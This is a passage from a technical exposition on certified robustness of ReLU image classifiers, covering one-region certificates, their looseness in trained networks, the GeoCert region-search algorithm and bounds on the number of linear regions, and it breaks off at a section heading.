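Suppose the distances to the neurons' hyperplanes are half-normal with scale 1, meaning they are distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Their density at zero is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so with 1,024 neurons the expected minimum is about 0.0012. The average distance to a single neuron's hyperplane is 0.80, roughly 650 times larger. Doubling the number of neurons halves the expected minimum. In a ten-class network, d_D is a minimum over only nine planes, which helps explain why d_B is usually smaller.

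The neurons are not actually independent, since those in a layer share their inputs and deeper ones depend on earlier ones. Dependence can at most halve the estimate if the density is highest at zero, as it is here. Even with dependence, the chance that at least one neuron switches within distance t is at most Npt, so integrating 1 − Npt from 0 to 1/(Np) gives a lower bound on the expected minimum of 1/(2Np), or about 0.0006. Dependence can raise the expected minimum much further, to 0.80 if all 1,024 neurons switch on the same hyperplane.

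Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove a lower bound of this kind. For random weights and biases and a random input from the unit cube, the expected distance to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. The constant gets smaller as the neurons' gradients get longer or the peak probability density of the biases increases. These two quantities play the role of p, because increasing either makes it more likely that some neuron switches near a given input.

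The theorem proves that the distance is not much smaller than 1/N on average, but not that it is as small as 1/N. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) similarly gives a lower bound on the expected distance to the decision boundary. Two lower bounds don't determine the ratio of the two distances, so theory of this kind cannot establish how loose a certificate is.

Experiments suggest that d_B is about that small. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95–98% and measured d_B at 10,000 random points, with each pixel having the same mean and variance as in the training images. The average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, rising at first and then falling. Points from the training and test sets gave similar results.

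For 1,024 neurons, that range is 0.0004 to 0.0015. The half-normal estimate of 0.0012 falls inside it partly by luck, because its scale of 1 was arbitrary. The experiments do support the dependence on 1/N. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change to an 8-bit image is one grey level in one pixel, which has length 1/255 ≈ 0.004. A certificate of 0.0015 therefore covers no other 8-bit image.

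Distances also vary widely around the average. In a network of depth 4 and width 16, Hanin and Rolnick found distances spread over many orders of magnitude. The independent model gives d_B an exponential distribution, so it predicts that about one input in 100 has a certificate at most one hundredth of the average.

### Other measurements of regions around data

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* measures how densely region boundaries fill the space around the data. Its formula multiplies the length of each neuron's gradient by the density of its bias, then sums over all neurons that can affect the output. Hanin and Rolnick's bound uses the same two factors, so in the independent model, halving the boundary density doubles the expected d_B. The paper also cites a finding that the number of regions near the data drops late in training, while robustness to attacks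 improves. Hanin and Rolnick followed training for only 20 epochs, so they may have stopped before such a drop.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) examines networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and California house prices, and reports that regions containing training data tend to have more neighbours than the upper bound on the average number of neighbours over all regions. An input in such a region has more facets around it than usual, although they need not be close.

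*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares training methods on a two-dimensional toy dataset. The ordinary supervised classifier had the most regions and the most elongated ones. A long, thin region can have a large area even though every point in it is close to an edge.

The radius of the largest ball that fits inside a region measures this thinness, and no input in the region can have a larger d_B. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) computed these radii and found the smallest in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's pre-activations to a standard mean and variance. A plausible reason is that centring pre-activations near zero places the switching hyperplanes in the middle of the data, which raises p.

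Neighbour counts, areas and inscribed balls are only indirect evidence about d_B, and much of this work uses small networks. For a large network, computing d_B on a sample of real inputs is safer than extrapolating from these results.

### Neurons with no effect on the output

Suppose we add a fourth neuron, ReLU(x₂ + 0.1), to the example network and give it an outgoing weight of 0. The output stays the same at every input, so the exact radius at the origin is still 2.5. But the new neuron adds a boundary at x₂ = −0.1, which reduces d_B from 1 to 0.1, so the exact radius is now 25 times the certificate.

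Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number ε makes the one-region certificate ε and the ratio of the exact radius to the certificate 2.5/ε. **This ratio can be arbitrarily large**, even among four-neuron networks that all compute the same function, so we cannot estimate the exact radius by multiplying the certificate by a fixed factor.

Two copies of ReLU(x₂ + 0.1) with outgoing weights 1 and −1 cancel each other, but they reduce the certificate as much as one copy with outgoing weight 0. But doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the function nor the certificate, because the distance formula divides by the length of the gradient.

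The certificate drops because it stops at the edge of the activation region. Singla and Feizi point out that this region may be smaller than the maximal region on which the network is affine. A certificate that stopped at the edge of the maximal affine region instead would be 1 at the origin with or without the fourth neuron.

Finding that edge is feasible with one hidden layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can detect whether the neurons that share a hyperplane cancel out. We add up the jumps these neurons cause in the output's gradient, and if the sum is zero for every class score, we can leave the hyperplane out of d_B. But with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the network has more than one linear region is NP-hard.

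The same distinction affects Hanin and Rolnick's distance formula. They define the region boundary as the set of points where the output's gradient is discontinuous, but compute the distance to it as a minimum over all neurons. If the nearest neuron has no effect on the output, that minimum is only a lower bound on the distance they define.

Neurons with exactly no effect seem to be rare in ordinary networks. Özkan and Hirsch show that in a randomly initialised network, a neuron switching on or off leaves the output's slope unchanged only if every neuron in some later layer is off. For a layer of 64 neurons, the chance of that is 2⁻⁶⁴. They also counted switches and bends in the output along segments, before and after training, and the two counts matched in all but six of 159,100 measurements. All six exceptions came from one trained network, where a switch changed the slope by about one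 part in a billion, too little for their numerical test to detect.

Those six cases point to a more practical problem, which is that a neuron with almost no effect shrinks the certificate as much as one with no effect. Suppose the fourth neuron contributes to the margin with a weight of −0.01 instead of 0. The function now bends at x₂ = −0.1, so even the maximal affine region ends there and the certificate is 0.1. Yet within distance 1 of the origin, this neuron can lower the margin by at most 0.011, and the margin would otherwise be at least 3. A radius of 1 is still safe, but proving it requires a bound on the neuron's effect.

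### How loose the bound is in trained networks

Croce and colleagues report average ℓ2 bounds for fully connected networks on MNIST, German traffic signs, and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. FC1 has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, and FC10 spreads the same number over ten layers. The relaxation column uses Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation, which replaces the graph of each neuron that might switch inside a ball with a convex set containing it. This lets it bound the network's output over the whole ball at once. The upper bounds come from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

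| Network | One-region certificate | Relaxation | Upper bound | Mean exact radius ÷ mean certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 3.1 to 7.7 |
| MNIST, FC10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 1.5 to 4.8 |
| Traffic signs, FC1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| Traffic signs, FC10 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FC1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FC10 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 1.2 to 2.1 |

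The last column follows from the other three, assuming that all the averages cover the same images. The mean exact radius lies between the relaxation's average and the upper bound's average, so on MNIST with FC1 it is between 3.1 and 7.7 times the one-region average. The larger radii certified by the relaxation prove that the one-region certificate is loose, which the attack alone could not do.

On traffic signs with FC1, one region was enough to give the exact radius for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. Croce and colleagues used the exact radius in both the lower-bound and upper-bound averages wherever they knew it, so the average upper bound of 0.69 is not evidence of a good attack. On the images with a known exact radius, the attack's distance was at least 10% too large in 2,330 cases and 235% too large in the worst case.

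All of these networks were trained with a penalty that pushes region boundaries away from the data, so the table shows the certificate under favourable conditions. For FC1 with ordinary training, the one-region method gave exact radii for only 0.02% of MNIST test images, 0.37% of Fashion-MNIST images and 1.12% of traffic signs. Croce and colleagues describe the regions of normally trained networks as too small for meaningful guarantees, but they give no average certificate for those networks.

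For MNIST, the top of Hanin and Rolnick's range gives an average d_B of 0.0015 for 1,024 neurons. The relaxation certified an average radius of 0.34 on a normally trained FC1 network, so the exact radius would be more than 200 times the one-region certificate on average. This estimate is rough, and only its order of magnitude is informative, because the two experiments used different architectures and may have scaled the pixels differently.

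Averages are also a poor guide to individual inputs. Suppose two inputs each have an exact radius of 1, and their certificates are 0.01 and 0.43. The average certificate is 0.22, so the ratio of the averages is about 4.5, but the individual ratios are 100 and 2.3. Because d_B can vary over orders of magnitude, a few inputs with large certificates can dominate the average. The averages also include misclassified images, for which the certificate guarantees that a wrong label will not change. On traffic signs with FC1, about 11% of the test images are misclassified.

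Comparisons between networks are uncertain for a similar reason. When Croce and colleagues added adversarial training (training on attacked images) to the Fashion-MNIST FC1 network, the average upper bound rose from 0.85 to 1.45, while the relaxation's average lower bound rose only from 0.50 to 0.66 and the one-region certificate only from 0.30 to 0.33. These results suggest that the label changes moved farther away while the region boundaries hardly moved, but the bounds would also allow the mean exact radius to have fallen from 0.85 to 0.66.

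Comparing the two bounds input by input avoids this problem. Singla and Feizi compared their certificate with DeepFool's distances and found only a small difference for some MNIST images, so both numbers must be close to the exact radius for those images.

### Finding the cause for a given input

The following checks show why a particular certificate is small. The example applies them at the origin, using the network with the fourth neuron, ReLU(x₂ + 0.1), whose outgoing weight is 0.

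1. **Compare d_B with d_D.** If d_D is no larger than d_B, the certificate is exact and there is nothing to fix. Here d_B = 0.1 and d_D = 4, so the certificate may be loose.
2. **Run an attack.** The attack's distance divided by d_B is the largest possible looseness. A cheap first attempt is to move to the nearest point on the nearest decision plane and, if the label is different there, bisect the path to find where it changes. In the example, that point is (4, 0), and bisection finds the change at (2.5, 0). The exact radius is therefore at most 25 times the certificate. This attempt fails at (1.1, 4), where the label is the same at the nearest point on the decision plane, so a stronger attack is necessary.
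3. **Sort the neurons by distance.** The distances here are 0.1, 1, 2 and 6. The large step from the first to the second shows that a single neuron is responsible for most of the loss.
4. **Cross that neuron's hyperplane and compare the gradients of the class scores on both sides.** If they are the same, the neuron has no effect at that crossing.

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) uses a comparison like the one in the last step to count maximal affine regions among a set of data points. The number of different gradients is a lower bound on the count, and the number of different activation patterns is an upper bound.

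Even if the gradients are equal at one crossing, a neuron in a deep network may affect the output elsewhere in the ball, so we can't ignore it on that basis alone. If all of its outgoing weights are 0, we can delete it without changing the output. Doing so in the example restores the certificate to 1. Deleting a neuron with small but nonzero outgoing weights produces a different network, and the new certificate applies only to that network.

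If the gradients differ, the margin at the crossing shows how far the bend is from a label change. After the deletion, the nearest crossing from the origin is at (1, 0), where 3 of the original 4 units of margin remain. The certificate ends there, before the label changes, so a method that also analyzes the region beyond the bend could improve it.

Repeating these checks over many inputs shows whether particular neurons are limiting the bound. If the same few neurons set d_B for almost every input, pruning or retraining them may help. If many neurons set it about equally often, removing the nearest one helps little. With independent distances, the second-nearest hyperplane is on average only twice as far as the nearest, and the hundredth about 100 times as far. Raising a typical certificate from 0.001 to 0.1 would therefore require dealing with roughly 100 hyperplanes.

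## Extending the certificate across neighbouring regions

For the input at the origin of the example network, the one-region certificate ends at x₁ = 1, where the margin is still 3. The network is also affine on the far side of that line, so the same calculation can continue there with new coefficients. A region search starts in the input's activation region, repeats the calculation in neighbouring regions one at a time, and raises the certified radius as it goes. If it runs long enough, the radius becomes exact.

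### Crossing a facet

Two regions that share a facet normally differ in the state of one neuron. Moving from one region to the other takes four steps:

1. Flip that neuron's entry in the activation pattern.
2. Recompute the affine functions of all later layers. Those of the neuron's own layer and of earlier layers stay the same, because they do not depend on whether the neuron is on.
3. Write down the new region's half-spaces, one per hidden neuron, with the flipped neuron's inequality reversed.
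4. Compute the new decision planes from the new class scores.

Crossing x₁ = 1 from region A turns the first neuron on. Its pre-activation, x₁ − 1, enters the margin with weight −1, so the margin changes from 4 − x₁ to 4 − x₁ − (x₁ − 1) = 5 − 2x₁, which is the margin in region B.

The same pattern holds in deep networks. Flipping neuron i changes every later pre-activation and every class score by a multiple of V_i·x + a_i, the neuron's own pre-activation. We find the multiples by passing the neuron's outgoing weights through the later layers once, with the other neurons' states held fixed, instead of repeating the full loop. Since V_i·x + a_i is 0 on the facet, the old and new functions agree there. We can therefore test a program by checking that both functions give the same class scores at any point on the facet.

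Distances need more care after the first crossing. In the input's own region, the distance to the nearest hyperplane is always the distance to the nearest facet, but this is not true of a region that does not contain the input. The line x₂ = 2 is 2 away from the origin, at (0, 2), and that point is not in region B. The facet of B on this line begins at (1, 2), which is √5 ≈ 2.236 away. An exact search therefore has to solve

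minimise ‖z − x‖ subject to z lying on the hyperplane and satisfying the region's other inequalities.

This is a linear program for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and a quadratic program for the ℓ2 norm, and standard solvers handle both in polynomial time. If no z satisfies the constraints, the hyperplane does not touch the region, so the search can skip it.

### When a facet flips exactly one neuron

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, prove that neighbouring regions differ in exactly one neuron if the network's parameters are in general position, meaning here that no two of the half-spaces defining a region have the same bounding hyperplane. The exceptions have measure zero, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this assumption with probability 1. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness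 of ReLU* (2020) proves a related result for any fully connected architecture, that for almost all parameters the boundaries of neurons in different layers cross without running along each other.

Real networks can still violate the assumption, for example if they contain a copied neuron. Two identical neurons switch on the same hyperplane, so flipping only one of them gives a pattern whose inputs all lie on that hyperplane. A program that discards such patterns would never check the region on the other side, and could certify a radius that is too large. Flipping all the neurons that share the hyperplane at once avoids this.

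Under similar assumptions, *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* proves that regions have at most 2d facets on average, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth. For a 784-pixel image, that bound is 1,568. Every region also has at least d facets, or as many facets as the first layer has neurons if that number is smaller. If the first layer has 1,024 neurons, every region therefore has at least 784 neighbours, and a search has to choose which to visit first.

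### Checking up to five neighbours

Croce and colleagues describe a short version of the search in an appendix. It keeps a lower bound l, the distance to the nearest hyperplane it has not yet crossed, and an upper bound u, the distance to the nearest label change inside the regions visited so far. If u is no larger than l, u is the exact radius. Otherwise, the search crosses the nearest hyperplane, updates both bounds and repeats. It stops after checking at most five neighbouring regions.

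This version sorts hyperplanes rather than facets. A hyperplane is never farther away than a facet it contains, so l is still a valid lower bound, but it may be smaller than necessary.

The upper bound needs more caution, and Croce and colleagues call their description a sketch because a full version has to distinguish several cases. At the point (1.1, 4) in region D of the example network, the nearest point on the decision plane is 1.16 away but lies in region C. If a program used 1.16 as the upper bound u, it would stop after crossing x₁ = 1, because the next hyperplane, x₂ = 2, is at distance 2. It would then report 1.16 as the exact radius. The true radius is 1.24, so 1.16 is still a valid lower bound here, but it is not exact.

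The next table shows the average ℓ2 certificates with and without neighbouring regions for the networks that Croce and colleagues trained to have large regions. The last column repeats the bounds from Wong and Kolter's relaxation.

| Network | One region | With up to five neighbours | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, FC10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Traffic signs, FC1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
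| Traffic signs, FC10 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FC1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FC10 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The average certified radius rose by 32% on MNIST with FC1 and by 37% on Fashion-MNIST with FC1. On traffic signs it had almost no room to improve, because one region already gave the exact radius for most images. The relaxation's average was at least as high for every network. The extra regions closed two thirds of the gap to the relaxation on Fashion-MNIST with FC10, but only 15% on MNIST with FC1.

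The training method probably limited these gains. For each training image, its penalty pushes away the closest 2% to 10% of hyperplanes at once. For a network of 1,024 neurons, that is at least 20 hyperplanes, and many of them may end up at similar distances from the image. After crossing five, the search would then meet a sixth that is barely farther away. A normally trained network might show a larger relative gain, but from a much smaller starting value.

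### GeoCert

Jordan and colleagues' GeoCert algorithm removes the limit on the number of regions and measures distances to facets. Given a point x in a union of polytopes, it finds the largest ball centred at x that fits in the union. For a single polytope, the ball's radius is the smallest distance from x to any of the hyperplanes bounding the polytope, as in the formula for d_B.

To apply this to a classifier, we cut each activation region along its decision planes and keep the part where the predicted class c has the highest score. The union of these clipped regions is the set of all inputs with label c, so an input's exact robustness radius is the radius of the largest ball centred on it that fits inside the union. Each facet of a clipped region is either a switching facet, where a neuron changes state and the label stays the same, or a decision facet, where another class ties with c.

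The algorithm stores facets in a priority queue, which always returns the facet closest to x.

1. Mark the region of x as visited and put the facets of its clipped region in the queue.
2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If it is a decision facet, stop. Its distance is the exact radius.
4. If it is a switching facet, find the region on the other side. If the search has not visited that region, mark it as visited and add its facets to the queue.
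5. Return to step 2.

The search has to mark regions as visited. Otherwise, opening region B would put its border with A back in the queue at distance 1, and the search would cross that border forever.

From the origin of the example network, the ℓ2 search proceeds as follows:

| Region visited | New facets and their distances | Smallest distance in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| A | border with B, 1; border with C, 2 | 1 |
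| B | border with D, 2.236; label change at x₁ = 2.5, 2.5 | 2 |
| C | border with D, 2.236; label change on x₁ + 4x₂ = 12, 2.910 | 2.236 |
| D | label change on 2x₁ + 4x₂ = 13, 2.907 | 2.236 |

After the visit to D, the border between C and D is still in the queue at distance 2.236. The search has already visited both sides of it, so it discards this facet. The next facet is the label change at distance 2.5, and the search stops. The certificate has risen from 1 to 2, then to 2.236, and then to the exact radius of 2.5.

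The search finds the nearest label change, at (2.5, 0), as soon as it visits region B. At that stage it has proved only that the exact radius is between 2 and 2.5, because regions C and D both contain points closer than 2.5 and the label could have changed at one of them. In general, GeoCert has to visit every region that contains points of label c closer than the exact radius.

In ℓ∞, the search again visits all four regions, but this time the nearest label change is in the last one, D. The border between A and B is at distance 1, and the other three borders are at distance 2. The decision facets are at distance 2.5 in B, 2.75 in C and 13/6 ≈ 2.17 in D. The search therefore stops at (13/6, 13/6) with the exact ℓ∞ radius, 13/6. Distances have to be measured to the facet itself rather than to the line containing it. In C, that line, x₁ + 4x₂ = 12, is only 2.4 away, at (2.4, 2.4), but this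 point is outside C.

In ℓ1, the search needs only three regions. The nearest point of region D is (1, 2), at distance 3, so the search reaches the label change at distance 2.5 before it would visit D.

An upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example reduces the work in each region. To get one, Jordan and colleagues first run a fast attack that starts from many random points near x and bisects the line from x to each adversarial example it finds. The search can then ignore any facet farther from x than the closest of these adversarial examples. In the example, an attack that found (3, 0) would let the search discard x₁ = 6 without solving an optimisation problem, because that line misses the square of half-width 3 around the origin.

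### Why the regions have to fit together

GeoCert treats each facet as a single object with one region on the other side. This would not work for an arbitrary union of polytopes. For example, if a horizontal rectangle and a vertical one overlap to form a cross, the vertical rectangle covers the middle of the horizontal one's top edge, so that edge is partly inside the union and partly on its boundary.

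In higher dimensions, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Jordan and colleagues construct an example from a flat slab and many thin walls that pass through it. In three dimensions, ten walls can cut each face of the slab into 56 pieces, although these eleven polytopes have only 22 constraints in total. In 784 dimensions, 100 walls can cut each face into 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, so any method that measured the distance to each piece separately would be impractical.

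In a polyhedral complex, any two polytopes that meet do so in a common face of both. Each facet is therefore either shared in full by two polytopes or belongs to only one, and the boundary of the union consists of the facets that belong to only one. If the polytopes have M constraints in total, they have at most M facets, so the boundary has at most M pieces. M still grows with the number of regions, so this bound does not make certification easy.

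Jordan and colleagues prove that the activation regions of a ReLU network form a polyhedral complex by adding the neurons one at a time. The first neuron's hyperplane cuts the input space into two half-spaces that share the cut as a facet. Every other neuron in the first layer cuts all the existing regions along one hyperplane, so the pieces still meet along whole faces. A neuron in a later layer has a different hyperplane in each region, but its pre-activation is continuous, so the cuts on both sides of a shared facet meet it in the same place. The network's outputs are also continuous, so the decision planes of neighbouring regions meet their shared facet in the same place too. In the example, the decision lines of B and D both meet x₂ = 2 at (2.5, 2), and those of C and D both meet x₁ = 1 at (1, 2.75). The clipped regions therefore also form a polyhedral complex.

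Two regions may share only a lower-dimensional face, as A and D do at the corner (1, 2). The queue does not need entries for such contacts. Any ball around the origin that extends past this corner into D also contains points of B and C, so the search must visit those regions anyway and reaches D through one of them.

### Why the bound is valid throughout the search

Let r be the smallest distance in the queue at any stage. We need to show that no point closer than r to x has a different label.

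Suppose some point z were closer to x than r but outside all the clipped regions visited so far. The segment from x to z starts inside these regions, so it must leave them at some point y. Because the regions form a complex, y lies on a facet that belongs to only one visited region. That facet must still be in the queue, because the search removes a switching facet only when it visits the region on the other side, and a decision facet only when it stops. The facet is therefore at least r from x. But y lies between x and z, so it is closer to x than r, which is a contradiction.

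Every point closer than r is therefore in a visited clipped region, where no class scores higher than c. A tie is also impossible, because it would put the point on a decision facet. All the decision facets found so far are in the queue at distance r or more, so r is a certificate.

When the facet at the head of the queue is a decision facet, its nearest point to x is at distance r, and another class ties with c there. The exact radius is therefore at most r. We have just shown that it is at least r, so it equals r.

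By the same argument, the certificate never falls. When the search visits a new region, the line from x to any of its facets must first leave the regions already visited. It does so through a facet that was in the queue, so the new facet cannot be closer than the old minimum. The search also has to end, since a network has finitely many regions and GeoCert visits each at most once.

A user can therefore stop the search at any time and keep the current value of r as a certificate. If facets are ordered by distance, the value of r after the first region is the one-region certificate. Jordan and colleagues also prove that other orderings are valid if their values never decrease along straight lines from x. One such ordering accounts for how quickly the margin can fall.

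As with the one-region certificate, the proof still holds if we consider only images with pixel values between 0 and 1. However, the program must not treat these limits as decision facets. The background pixels of an MNIST image are exactly 0, so the image lies on many of the limits, and the program would otherwise return a radius of 0.

### How many regions the search visits

Raising a certificate a hundredfold requires crossing about 100 hyperplanes if their distances are independent. The number of regions can be far larger, because a hyperplane that crosses others inside the ball splits more than one region. In the example, two switching lines enter the ℓ2 ball of radius 2.5 and divide it into four regions.

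A simple model shows how fast this number grows with the radius. Suppose the hyperplanes near an input lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on, and are perpendicular to each other, as randomly oriented hyperplanes in high dimensions nearly are. The region beyond the first two hyperplanes is then √(1² + 2²) = √5 away, just as D is from the origin. In general, the squared distance to a region is the sum of the squared distances to the hyperplanes in between. To certify a radius of 10, the search has to visit every region whose sum is below 100. There are 133 of these regions, including the input's own, although only nine hyperplanes enter the ball. For a radius of 100, there are about three trillion.

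In the example, a different search could follow the decision boundary through B, D and C without visiting A. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses this approach for functions that separate the safe states of a control system from the unsafe ones. Starting in a region that the boundary passes through, the algorithm crosses only the facets that the boundary also crosses. It finds every such region if the boundary is connected, but otherwise it can miss whole pieces. A classifier's decision boundary may have many separate pieces, and the algorithm might never reach the one nearest the input. GeoCert searches outwards from x, so it does not depend on the boundary being connected.

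### Experiments with GeoCert

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on two small fully connected networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST. One has 70 hidden neurons in layers of 10, 50 and 10, and the other has 40 in two layers of 20. They averaged the radii over 128 random validation images and compared GeoCert with Fast-Lip and mixed-integer programming (MIP), an exact method that gives the neurons' on/off choices to a general-purpose solver.

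| Network and norm | Fast-Lip's bound | Exact radius | GeoCert, seconds | MIP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 neurons, ℓ2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.789 | 4.030 |
| 40 neurons, ℓ2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.852 | 5.831 |
| 70 neurons, ℓ∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.300 | 0.947 |
| 40 neurons, ℓ∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.031 | 0.689 |

GeoCert and MIP gave the same exact radii, which is evidence that both implementations are correct. MIP was faster in every case, by a factor of 1.2 to 5.9. Fast-Lip reached about 82% of the exact radius in ℓ2 and 71% in ℓ∞, and took roughly a hundredth of a second.

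The exact radii also show how much an attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. GeoCert's average ℓ2 distance was 31.6% smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's, so the attack's average was about 46% too large.

GeoCert's main advantage should be that it produces a useful bound before it finishes. To test this, Jordan and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and gave each method 300 seconds per image, which was too short for either exact method to finish. They report the ℓ2 bounds for five random images:

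| Image | MIP | GeoCert | Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.251 | 1.782 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.356 | 1.319 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.620 | 1.501 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.499 | 1.975 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.402 | 1.871 |

GeoCert's bound is the largest for all five images, 3% to 28% above Fast-Lip's. In this test it used the ordering based on how quickly the margin can fall, which let it start from Fast-Lip's bound and improve on it.

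The comparison with MIP is less convincing. MIP can only confirm or reject a given radius, and the experiment used radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. For all five images, MIP confirmed the largest of these values below GeoCert's bound. MIP might also have confirmed 2.25 for the first image if the experiment had included it, so the coarse list of radii could explain the whole difference.

The networks are also unusually simple. For the one with 70 neurons, Jordan and colleagues counted the regions in growing ℓ∞ balls around several images until the balls covered every possible image. They found at most 73 regions, out of 2⁷⁰ conceivable activation patterns. The first hidden layer has only 10 neurons, and penalizing large weights during training probably reduced the number of regions further. A network with 1,024 neurons in its first layer could have far more regions.

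In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), one reviewer considered 128 images too few for reliable conclusions and objected that the experiments covered only one type of network. Another was not convinced that GeoCert, the paper's method, is tractable for deep networks. Jordan and colleagues replied that the results hold for more images and that GeoCert keeps its advantage under a time limit on larger networks.

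An appendix to the paper adds networks that classify all ten digits. With facets ordered by distance, GeoCert visited the following number of regions per image, averaged over 50 images:

| Task | 70 neurons | 40 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 5.1 | 25.6 |
| All ten digits | 17.1 | 90.3 |

The network with more neurons needed fewer regions, so the total number of neurons is a poor predictor of the computation required. A likely reason is that the 70-neuron network has a narrow first layer, so all its later neurons depend on only ten values.

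These averages show that at least some images needed more than one region, but they do not show how much the extra regions raised the certificate. A search that visits five regions could improve the one-region certificate by 1% or by a factor of ten. Jordan and colleagues present GeoCert as an extension of the one-region methods, but they compare it only with Fast-Lip and MIP and do not report the one-region certificate for their networks. They could have measured the gain with little extra work, because the search computes that certificate in its first step, when it orders facets by distance.

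## Reducing the cost of searching many regions

The running time of a region search depends on how many regions it visits, how many convex programs it solves in each, and how long each program takes. When GeoCert processes facets in order of distance, it has to visit every region that meets the ball of the exact radius. Jordan and colleagues note that each region may require one program per hidden neuron.

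In the model with perpendicular hyperplanes at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on, certifying a radius of 10 requires searching 133 regions. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, that could mean solving about 136,000 convex programs. A good upper bound removes most of them. If an attack has already found a label change at distance 10, only the nine hyperplanes closer than that matter, which leaves at most about 1,200 programs.

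In a deep network, a later neuron's hyperplane differs from region to region, so checking it against the upper bound in every region takes some computation. Jordan and colleagues therefore also bound every pre-activation over the whole remaining ball. If the bounds show that a neuron cannot switch anywhere in the ball, the search can ignore it in every region. This reduces the work per region, but the number of regions is harder to reduce.

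### How many regions a network can have

With one hidden layer, the regions are the pieces into which n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space. A classical result by Zaslavsky limits their number to

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the n hyperplanes. For three neurons and two inputs the limit is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The example network has only six regions because the lines x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 6 are parallel. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the limit is 2ⁿ and rules nothing out.

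For deep networks, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound that depends on how the neurons are arranged. With L hidden layers of n₁ to n_L neurons, the number of regions is at most the sum of

C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁ to j_L from 0 upwards in which no j_l exceeds the number of inputs, n_l, or n_i − j_i for any earlier layer i. This last condition reflects a loss of dimension. If only three neurons of an earlier layer are on in some region, that layer maps the region to a set of at most three dimensions, and later layers can only cut up that set.

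The same four neurons can therefore produce very different numbers of regions. For a network with at least four inputs, the bound gives:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Bound on the number of regions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 3, then 1 | 15 |
| 2, then 2 | 11 |
| 1, then 3 | 5 |

In the last row, the first neuron is off on one side of its hyperplane, so the later layer receives a constant input there and that side is a single region. On the other side, the three later neurons all depend on one number, so their hyperplanes are parallel and make at most four regions. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect. They also prove that, with at least as many inputs as neurons, the maximum number of regions is lower for a deep network with layers of equal width than for a network with the same number of neurons in one layer.

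These limits poorly predict how much computation certification takes. For GeoCert's test network with layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons, the formula gives about 9 × 10¹³ regions, against 6 × 10¹¹ for the network with two layers of 20. Yet GeoCert visited only about a fifth as many regions per image in the first network as in the second. The limits cover every network an architecture allows, so they don't measure how many regions a trained network has or how many lie near a given image.

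Exact counts would be more informative but are hard to obtain. Serra and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to count regions in MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons in two layers. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. The proof starts from a set of hyperplanes through the origin and builds a network with one neuron per hyperplane, oriented so that all the neurons are active at some point. The network sums the neurons' outputs, which gives a different affine function on each piece of the space divided by the hyperplanes. The network therefore has exactly as many regions as there are pieces, and counting the pieces is a known #P-complete problem. With two or more hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm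 can estimate the count even within an exponential factor, under standard complexity assumptions.

Researchers have nevertheless kept writing programs that list regions. The same paper cites several recent ones, including an algorithm by Gaines and Bi (2026) that starts in one region and moves from neighbour to neighbour, as GeoCert does. Others list only the regions in a bounded part of the input space. Such a program could certify a radius r by listing every region in the ball of that radius and checking each for a label change. But unless it listed the regions in order of distance, it would certify nothing until the list was complete.

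Searching fewer dimensions takes less computation. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes methods that count regions along a line by repeatedly finding the nearest hyperplane in each layer, and others that count them in the affine subspace spanned by a set of samples. These counts measure how finely a network divides the space between data points, but they cannot certify a ball because an adversarial example may lie in any direction.

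### Ordering facets by distance and margin

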